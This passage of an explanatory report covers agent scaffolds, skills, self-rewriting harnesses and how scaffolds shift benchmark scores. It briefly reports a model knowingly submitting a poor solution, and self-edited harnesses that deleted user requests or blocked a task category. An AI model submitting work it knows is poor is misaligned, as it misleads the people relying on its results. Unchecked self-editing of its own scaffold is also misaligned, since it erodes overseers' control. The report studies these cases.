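2. If the letter describes damage in transit, ask for a photograph.
3. Run refund.py to calculate the amount.
```

The first two lines are a program only in the sense that a model will probably follow them. Nothing forces it to, just as nothing forced ChatGPT to follow the capitalized instructions in Wolfram's plugin. The script in the last line, however, calculates the same amount every time it runs on the same order. An agent can also write a skill itself by saving code that worked and adding a SKILL.md file that explains when to use it.

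According to *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026), tool builders too can now supply such instructions with their tools, using Anthropic's latest MCP features. These features also let them run long jobs in the background and require a person's approval before risky actions. A payment company could then publish its refund procedure alongside its refund tool, and every shop's agent could read both.

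### Prompts and Python with shared variables

Skills keep English and code in separate files. When a programmer puts a prompt inside an ordinary program, the two still usually run apart. The programmer converts the data to text, sends it to the model, and writes more code to turn the reply back into data. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, remove this step with a system called Nightjar, in which a passage of English can use the variables of the Python program around it. In Nightjar's notation, part of the refund program might read:

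```python
letter = read_next_letter()
"""natural
Decide whether <policy> covers the complaint in <letter>.
Save True or False as <:covered>.
"""
if covered:
    pay(refund_amount(order))
```

Angle brackets mark a variable that the English passage reads, and a colon marks one that it writes. When Python reaches the passage, it hands control to a model. The model requests the value of "letter" from Python, makes its decision and requests that Python set "covered". The ordinary code then continues. These requests work much like tool calls, except that the tools are the basic operations of the programming language. The model can also change part of a larger object or break out of a loop.

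One of the test programs answers questions about a network of academic papers and updates it on request. In the conventional version, the model wrote out the whole updated network, which makes mistakes more likely, and it handled 33% of requests correctly. In the Nightjar version, the model changed only the relevant entry and handled 83% correctly, but took 77 seconds on average, compared with 31. Across all their test programs, Cheng, Weber and colleagues report accuracy 4% to 19% higher than with conventional versions and 39.6% fewer lines of code. Running times ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 times those of the conventional versions.

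Sharing variables makes programs shorter, but it also lets a model's mistakes affect more of the program. If a model misreads a letter in a conventional program, it can only return a wrong answer, but in Nightjar it might also alter the order.

### Models that build their own tools

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a model writing software for its own use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra could run code in a sandbox through a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which was not used for its headline scores. It built tools for each game, including parsers that turned the board into data, models of the game's state, planners and search programs. In the longer runs, these tools grew into small software libraries.

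In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a way through, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared those predictions with what happened. The model had therefore built an abstraction of the game and a way to test it.

Tools that a model makes for itself are less useful when tasks vary. Mak and colleagues gave agents a folder that persisted between tasks and encouraged them to save reusable tools there. On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 created 21 tools and reused 12 in later tasks, and GPT-5.5 created 12 and reused 6. Their scores did not detectably improve. For GPT-5.5, 83.7% of calls to saved tools succeeded, compared with 88.3% for code it wrote afresh. Saved tools are plausibly more useful in games because the rules carry over from level to level, while what an agent learns from one office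 task is of little use in the next. A model also has less reason to keep a program if it can write a suitable one in seconds.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

A scaffold is a program, so a model that can write code can rewrite the scaffold it runs in. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early version of this idea, the 2024 Self-Taught Optimizer, which repeatedly prompted a model for better versions of a program and kept the one with the highest score.

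*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started four models from a 49-line scaffold with a short prompt, a shell and a loop. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The same model, running in the same scaffold, then read the complete records and chose its own edits to the scaffold's code, while its weights stayed fixed. The limit on new lines fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last because models in earlier trials had kept adding rules that suited single tasks.

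On tasks held back for testing, GLM-5.3's average score rose from 53.8% to 59.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 55.7% to 60.6%. Both models then scored about as well as they did in Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that engineers had built. GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than two points, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 46.5% to 37.2%.

All four models added time limits for commands, cut very long outputs, and shortened the history when it approached the model's input limit. These simple fixes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 34% to 90% on one benchmark that the models had not practised on. With the original scaffold, a single search could return more text than the model could take in, which ended the task. GPT-5.6 Sol also added a reviewer, a fresh session of the same model that checks the result without seeing the earlier reasoning.

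Luna's first edit deleted parts of the history that the model still needed, sometimes including the user's requests, so the model kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna mistook the resulting long runs for pointless repetition and shortened the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The set-up couldn't prevent this because it accepted any edit that ran without crashing. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, in a later round, added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible.

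*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure. The model proposes small edits, and the software tests each one on both the tasks used for improvement and held-out tasks, then merges only the edits that pass. This takes more computing, but it checks a model's edits the way programmers expect their own to be checked.

### How dependable are the results?

Suppose a program has 100 steps that depend on a model. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole program finishes correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Improving a model that much can be difficult, but a scaffold can sometimes get a similar result by catching failures and trying again. If a step succeeds with probability p and the scaffold catches a share c of failures and retries each of them once, the step's chance of success becomes

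p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this is 0.99891, and 100 such steps succeed about 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, that a failed attempt does no damage, and that the scaffold never classifies a success as a failure. The table shows what happens when some of these conditions change.

| Steps that succeed 99% of the time at first | Chance that all 100 succeed |
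|---|---|
| No retries | 37% |
| Catch 90% of failures, retry once | 90% |
| Catch only 50% of failures | 60% |
| Catch 90%, but only half of the retries work | 58% |
| Catch 90%, but also redo 5% of correct steps | 85% |

The last line assumes that repeating a step is harmless. If the step is a payment, a false alarm could pay the customer twice.

Agents recover from many reported failures. In Mak and colleagues' tests on TheAgentCompany, about 92% of shell calls reported success, and a typical task took 13 calls. If every failed call had ruined its task, agents would have completed roughly a third of the tasks, but they fully solved about half. After 76% of failures, the agent's next call began with the same command, which suggests that the agent was trying to correct the mistake.

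Wrong answers are harder to catch than crashes because they produce no error message. In Xu's experiment, the rewritten scaffolds almost eliminated runs that ended in a crash, but for the three models that improved, wrong answers stayed about as common or became more common. A scaffold may therefore catch nearly all crashes but very few wrong answers, such as the misread letters in the table.

Moving work into code also reduces the number of steps that depend on the model. In the expenses check, fetching and adding up 20 people's expenses one by one takes 40 such steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all 40 succeed 67% of the time. A single program that is correct 90% of the time does better, although any mistake in it may affect all 20 people.

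More tools do not always make a system more dependable. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested six models and one multi-model system on 361 desktop tasks, first with only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and then with 158 tools added. OpenAI's o3 had written some of the tools, and human reviewers checked them all. The table shows the results with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

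| System | Success, screen only | Success, with tools | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 → 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 → 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 → 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 → 20.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 → 37.2 |

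Qwen2.5-VL was the exception. With the tools, it needed more steps, and its success rate on tasks where reviewers had judged a tool useful fell from 12.3% to 11.7%. Combining tools was hard even for the best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It succeeded on 16.7% of tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, and on none of them without the tools. Listing the tools in random instead of alphabetical order, which should make no difference, raised Gemini's success rate on tasks with no useful tool from 9.9% to 18.0%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-5.4 are much stronger at desktop work.

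An average success rate also doesn't measure how consistently a model solves each task, which a programmer needs to know. A model that scores 50% might always solve the same half of the tasks, in which case a developer could give it only those. Or it might solve every task half the time, in which case it would get the same task right five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

Rai's experiment comes closer to the dependability that software needs. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote code and was given descriptions of the return values, it completed 237 of 238 tasks across two sets of 119. However, the tasks were variations on 21 templates in a simulated world, and even if all 238 had been unrelated, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

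### Code or natural language?

The argument for ordinary code is that a model has to write it only once. The finished program runs without the model, takes almost no compute to rerun and gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can test its parts separately. Models also seem to turn to code-like notation when a task requires precision. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, even without a sandbox, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. On this view, people will describe what they want in English, models will write the programs, and computers will continue to run code.

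The first argument for natural language is that some judgements can't be written as code. Even a refund program written in Python has to contain an instruction in English, and the refund depends on how well the model follows it. English instructions can also handle requests that the programmer did not foresee, as Nightjar did with the network of papers. Finally, staff who know a shop's refund policy can read and correct a skill file, but few of them could check a Python script.

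The experiments favour code for steps that can be exact, such as loops, sums and moving data between tools, but they give no reason to expect code to replace English for judgement. It is still unsettled whether developers should keep and maintain the code or the English description. Programmers seldom read the machine code a compiler produces, because they can rely on it to preserve the program's meaning. But a model may turn the same English description into a different program each time, so a shop that keeps only the description would have to retest its refund program whenever a model rewrites it.

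## How much does the software around a model change its scores?

One model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on its tools and scaffold. In Xu's experiment, two models each gained about five points by rewriting the scaffolds they ran in, while their weights stayed fixed. Other researchers have compared ready-made scaffolds and found anything from no detectable difference to gaps of nearly 50 points.

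### With and without tools

The simplest way to measure the effect of tools is to give a model the same test with and without them. AI companies sometimes publish both scores in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists such pairs of scores for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Two of the pairs come from Chartography, a test on charts, and BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

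Slightly older pairs of scores, with and without tools, exist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge. The notes in *Humanity's Last Exam* give both scores for Claude Mythos Preview, and a forum summary of Anthropic's *System Card* from June 2026 gives them for its successor, Mythos 5. The last column of the table shows how many points each model recovered with tools, out of those it missed without them.

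| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Missed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 89 | 69% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 92 | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Best earlier Claude model | 49 | 65 | 31% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 83 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 13% |

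Tools added fewer points to Fable 5.2's scores than to those of earlier models. The gain was 19 points on Chartography, down from 25, and 8 on BenchCAD, down from 16. But a model that already scores 75 has fewer points left to gain. As a share of the points missed without tools, the gain hardly changed on either test, so the smaller gains don't show that the newer model needs tools less.

A better model can sometimes make up for having no tools. On BenchCAD, Fable 5.2 scored 75 without tools, beating the best earlier Claude model, which scored 65 with them. But on Chartography, it scored 73 without tools, well below Opus 5.5's 89 with them. Python presumably lets a model enlarge part of a chart and measure it, which is hard to replace with better reasoning.

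A "with tools" score can also reflect other parts of the scaffold. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, but its scaffold also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, which let the model work through up to 3 million tokens per question. Some of its 7.9-point gain may therefore come from working longer. Web access also risks inflating the score, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sites with such discussions, had another Claude model check the transcripts for answers copied from the web, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

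Training affects these gaps too. Cheng and colleagues' model did worse with an interpreter until they trained it to use one.

### Three ways of organising the same work

Most agents have tools, and their developers must choose how the scaffold organises the work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Of these, 53 came from level 1, the easiest, and 86 from level 2.

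In ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it has an answer. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles, splitting the task into parts, carrying them out with tools, and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a complete plan without access to tools, and a fresh session then carries it out.

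Starace tested five models, published the predictions before collecting any data, and gave each model three attempts at each question in each scaffold. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, excluding attempts that a software fault cut short.

| Model | Gap at level 1 | Gap at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
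| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. A difference this large can change which model scores higher. At level 2, GPT-5.5 was about 20 points ahead of Opus 4.7 when both ran in ReAct, but about 6 points behind in Planner-Actor-Rater.

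Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the three Claude models, this was true at level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 3 for Opus, the largest. But at level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all five models. Perhaps the level 1 questions are so easy for a strong model that a better scaffold can't raise its score much.

The 28-point gap for Opus at level 2 excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault. The fault affected only the Claude models, and for Opus and Sonnet it occurred mostly in the two planning scaffolds. If the interrupted attempts count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them is probably fairer to the scaffolds, but the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may have been on easier questions.

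The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a more serious problem. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The search tool may explain as much of Opus's large gap as the planning does. Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct at level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, differences that could be chance. If planning were the cause, it is hard to see why it would help one company's models so much more than the others'.

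The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so differences between their scores are easier to attribute to how they organised the work. At level 2, Gemini scored 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% in planner-then-executor. At level 1, however, Haiku scored 22.6% in planner-then-executor, clearly worse than in Planner-Actor-Rater. Organising the work differently can thus change a score by ten points or more with the same tools, but a scaffold that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

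ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per level 2 attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. Some of the difference may reflect the extra steps that browsing takes. ReAct also recovered from errors least often. When a tool call failed, 38% of ReAct attempts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor.

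Starace ran every model with reasoning mode off, mainly to control cost. People usually leave reasoning on for hard tasks, and a model that already plans while reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that prompts it to plan.

### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the price

A scaffold can change the cost of a correct answer even more than the chance of getting one. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes agents' accuracy and cost on tests that include programming, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard usually runs each model in both a general scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python, and a specialist scaffold built for the particular test.

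In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold each year, which would make the best switches worth roughly two years of progress. Typical switches achieved much less, and some specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens.

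Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to a logit,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. A rise from 94% to 95% adds 0.19 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Price and the choice of test together explained about 52% of the variation in the logits. Gundlach and colleagues then added either the identity of the model or the identity of the scaffold, and the scaffold improved the explanation more.

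This result doesn't mean that scaffolds generally matter more than models. All 18 models were leading models of their time, and adding one as weak as GPT-3.5 would presumably have increased the share that models explain. Holding the price fixed also hides part of the difference between models, because stronger models tend to cost more. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one test, so it's hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the test's.

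A scaffold's measured gain also depends on the baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They compared most scaffolds with one general scaffold that already had tools. Many would have shown much larger gains over a baseline without tool calls.

Some scaffolds helped every model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialist scaffold made models both cheaper and more accurate across the board. On GAIA, a specialist scaffold called Open Deep Research helped some models and harmed others, which changed their ranking. Gundlach and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the share of pairs of models that keep their order is

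(1 + τ) / 2

For GAIA, τ was 0.17, so only about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. Rankings on SciCode, another programming test, changed much less. Starace cites a larger comparison by Ndzomga (2026), with 33 scaffolds and eight tests, in which the order of the models stayed stable even though their scores varied. A ranking is probably more reliable than a score, but it may still change with the scaffold.

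Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, when they ran in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic benefits from developing its models and Claude Code together. That explanation would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that training a model in one scaffold helps it most in that scaffold, but the leaderboard data are not enough to confirm it.

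### No advantage for Claude Code or Codex

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a test that found no advantage for Claude Code over METR's own plain scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a skilled person. Critics had suspected that using plain scaffolds led METR to underestimate the models, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex.

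METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and a METR scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR used a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be luck. It drew many new sets of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated both time horizons for each set. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to the 50% expected from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant, because by the usual standard one scaffold would have to win at least 97.5% of the samples.

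The scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

Behavior in the transcripts may explain why the commercial scaffolds did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more for the user, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it several times used up most of them through a script that never printed the answers. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its tests run unattended.

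The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that two scaffolds perform equally well. METR thought small changes to the prompts might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for use with Codex. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a somewhat smaller gain would still be large.

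METR's finding is compatible with the hundredfold savings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR measured which tasks a model could complete, not what they cost, so a much cheaper scaffold could have tied with an expensive one. METR also used strong baselines. It compared each commercial scaffold with whichever METR scaffold had seemed to suit the model better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

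The kind of task probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. GAIA questions often depend on finding something on the web, so a good search tool can make a large difference. Much of the work in METR's tests is software engineering, for which a model needs little more than a way to run commands and edit files. Mak and colleagues similarly found no detectable benefit from adding narrow tools to a shell. Starace cites a study by Gringras (2026), with 62,808 runs on safety benchmarks, in which scaffolds had little effect as long as the question format stayed the same.

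### When the scaffold throws away the model's reasoning

The largest recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions in which GPT-6 Astra built its own software. These gaps have a different cause, since the two scaffolds behind the main scores differ only in how they handle the model's memory. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, models get no code interpreter or web search unless ARC Prize declares it.

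OpenAI began investigating this in July 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official test. The model writes private reasoning before each move, but the official scaffold deleted that reasoning after the move and kept only a record of past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and in long games it also lost its earliest observations.

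OpenAI then changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting old material. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

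When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize tested it with two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model decides which notes to carry forward, and its best score was 62.7%. The provider's scaffold uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting conversations, and the model's best score with it was 99.9%. The table gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

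| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning usually helps a lot in the standard scaffold, presumably because the model has to reconstruct so much at each move, but it makes almost no difference in the provider's scaffold. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the variation of a few points in the last column may be noise. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% result.

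The top row doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the provider's scaffold still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the rest of the conversation may therefore matter more than keeping the reasoning. The published scores only measure the two features together, so they don't show which matters more.

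The way ARC Prize calculates scores makes the gap look larger. For each level of a game, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level. A model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. Forgetting leads to repeated exploration, and the formula punishes repetition heavily, so a moderate loss of memory can cost a model much of its score.

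The gap remained in later models. The table combines Mowshowitz's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 with figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

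Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold, whether its score is 79% or the 81.2% that Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the providers' own scaffolds, but all three models score so close to the maximum there that the test barely distinguishes them. Models have also improved greatly with the standard scaffold alone, in which no leading model reached 1% in March 2026.

Tools can also raise ARC-AGI-3 scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema on the same public games where it had scored 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, with higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result,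 which raises the total somewhat. The reruns are unlikely to account for a difference of 57 points, so writing and running code probably added a good deal beyond what better memory alone provided.

### Which score measures the model?

OpenAI gave the 99.9% score in the second paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Many reports then compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had run in the standard scaffold. TNW admitted to making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

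ARC Prize designed the test to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. In its experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted scaffold and scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew, but 0% on one they didn't. ARC Prize also wants to compare companies under identical conditions, and believes a truly general AI should need only a minimal interface and its own notes.

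OpenAI replies that every score, even one from a minimal scaffold, reflects choices about settings, prompts and scaffolds. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both run them that way. A test that deletes this reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions that few users will encounter.

The Duke result is a good argument against scaffolds that contain people's knowledge of a game, but OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about any game, and any developer can switch them on. The comparison with human testers also favours OpenAI. The testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that they did not have.

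ARC Prize has a stronger case about comparisons between companies. Outsiders can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's system carries forward, and each company manages memory in its own way, so a gap between two companies' scores may come from the memory system rather than the model. For example, OpenAI's July result put GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* pointed out that Opus 5 had earned its score in the standard scaffold and would probably have scored higher in Claude Code.

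ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them separately. This seems right, because the standard score shows how models compare given the same limited memory, while the provider's score is closer to what a customer will get. Gundlach and colleagues give similar advice for leaderboards in general. They recommend testing each model in the scaffold people will actually use to predict ordinary use, and taking the best result from several scaffolds to find the most a model can do. Starace adds that trying even one alternative scaffold is an easy way to check whether a score depends heavily on the first.

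## Do tools speed up the growth of capabilities?

A new tool or a better scaffold can immediately add tens of points to a model's score. If the system then improves at its old pace, the tool has raised its capability by a fixed amount without changing the rate of growth. Tools speed up growth only if new gains keep arriving, existing tools become more valuable over time, or tools help people build better models sooner.

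We can't tell from test scores alone whether tools speed up the growth of capabilities, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a test of desktop work may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes converting such gains into a common unit, the amount of computing used in training.

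### Measuring tools in training compute

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its main training run, such as a new tool, prompt or scaffold. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
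2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. A model without tools would presumably need more compute than GPT-3 to do as well, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives their estimates for tools, along with the one-time compute needed to train the model to use them, as a share of the original training compute.

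| Enhancement | Highest gain from the tool | Other results | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 | above 7 on question answering, none on translation | about 0.1% |
| WebGPT | above 13 | above 220 on a truthfulness test when it also picked the best of several answers | about 0.01% |
| Text retrieval added to a model | above 43 | almost none on two of four datasets | under 3.3% |

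The costs are small compared with the cost of training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.1% of that is $50,000, not counting the researchers' labour.

The gains are much less certain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, usually one paper per enhancement, so they could often establish only a lower bound. Researchers tend to publish tests that suit their methods, and a high figure may mean only that extra training does little for that task. The WebGPT figure also comes from comparing models trained on different numbers of human browsing demonstrations, so it measures the value of more training with a browser rather than the value of having one. The models are also small and old by today's standards. When Davidson and colleagues used newer models to re-estimate the gain from asking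 a model to reason step by step, the gain was smaller.

The measure doesn't work for tools that let a model act. No amount of training would let a pure-text model reserve a restaurant table, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. Gundlach and colleagues later did something similar when they converted changes of scaffold into years of falling prices, but they measured the cost of running a model, not of training it.

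### Eleven months, once

To convert a compute-equivalent gain into time, one needs to know how fast training is becoming more efficient anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability to its training compute, F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

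Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b captures everything else that improves a model. Across three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

At a sixfold improvement per year, a one-time gain of factor G is worth ln(G)/ln(6) years of progress. A fivefold gain is therefore worth 0.90 years, or about 11 months. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, since estimates from the Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, the same gain would be worth about five months.

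The next table compares a one-time fivefold gain with a faster rate of growth. Figures are multiples of the starting efficiency, and the ninefold rate is hypothetical.

| Year | Sixfold growth | Sixfold growth after a one-time fivefold gain | Ninefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 | 180 | 81 |
| 3 | 216 | 1,080 | 729 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 6,480 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 38,880 | 59,049 |

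The one-time gain puts a system 11 months ahead and keeps it there. The faster rate gives no advantage at the start and takes four years to catch up with the one-time gain, after which its lead keeps growing.

Gains from tools can't simply be added to the sixfold figure, because the two overlap. Ho and colleagues calculate b from the part of released models' scores that training compute doesn't explain, and those models have already been through post-training. Many of the scores also come from outside testers who used different scaffolds for different models. Where a test allowed tools, b already includes their benefit. The sixfold figure probably includes much of the gain from post-training, but it doesn't show what share comes from tools. A fivefold gain on one narrow task is also a smaller advance than a fivefold gain across all 38 tests.

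### What caused the acceleration of 2024?

Progress sped up after tools arrived. The research group Epoch AI maintains a capability index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

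Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

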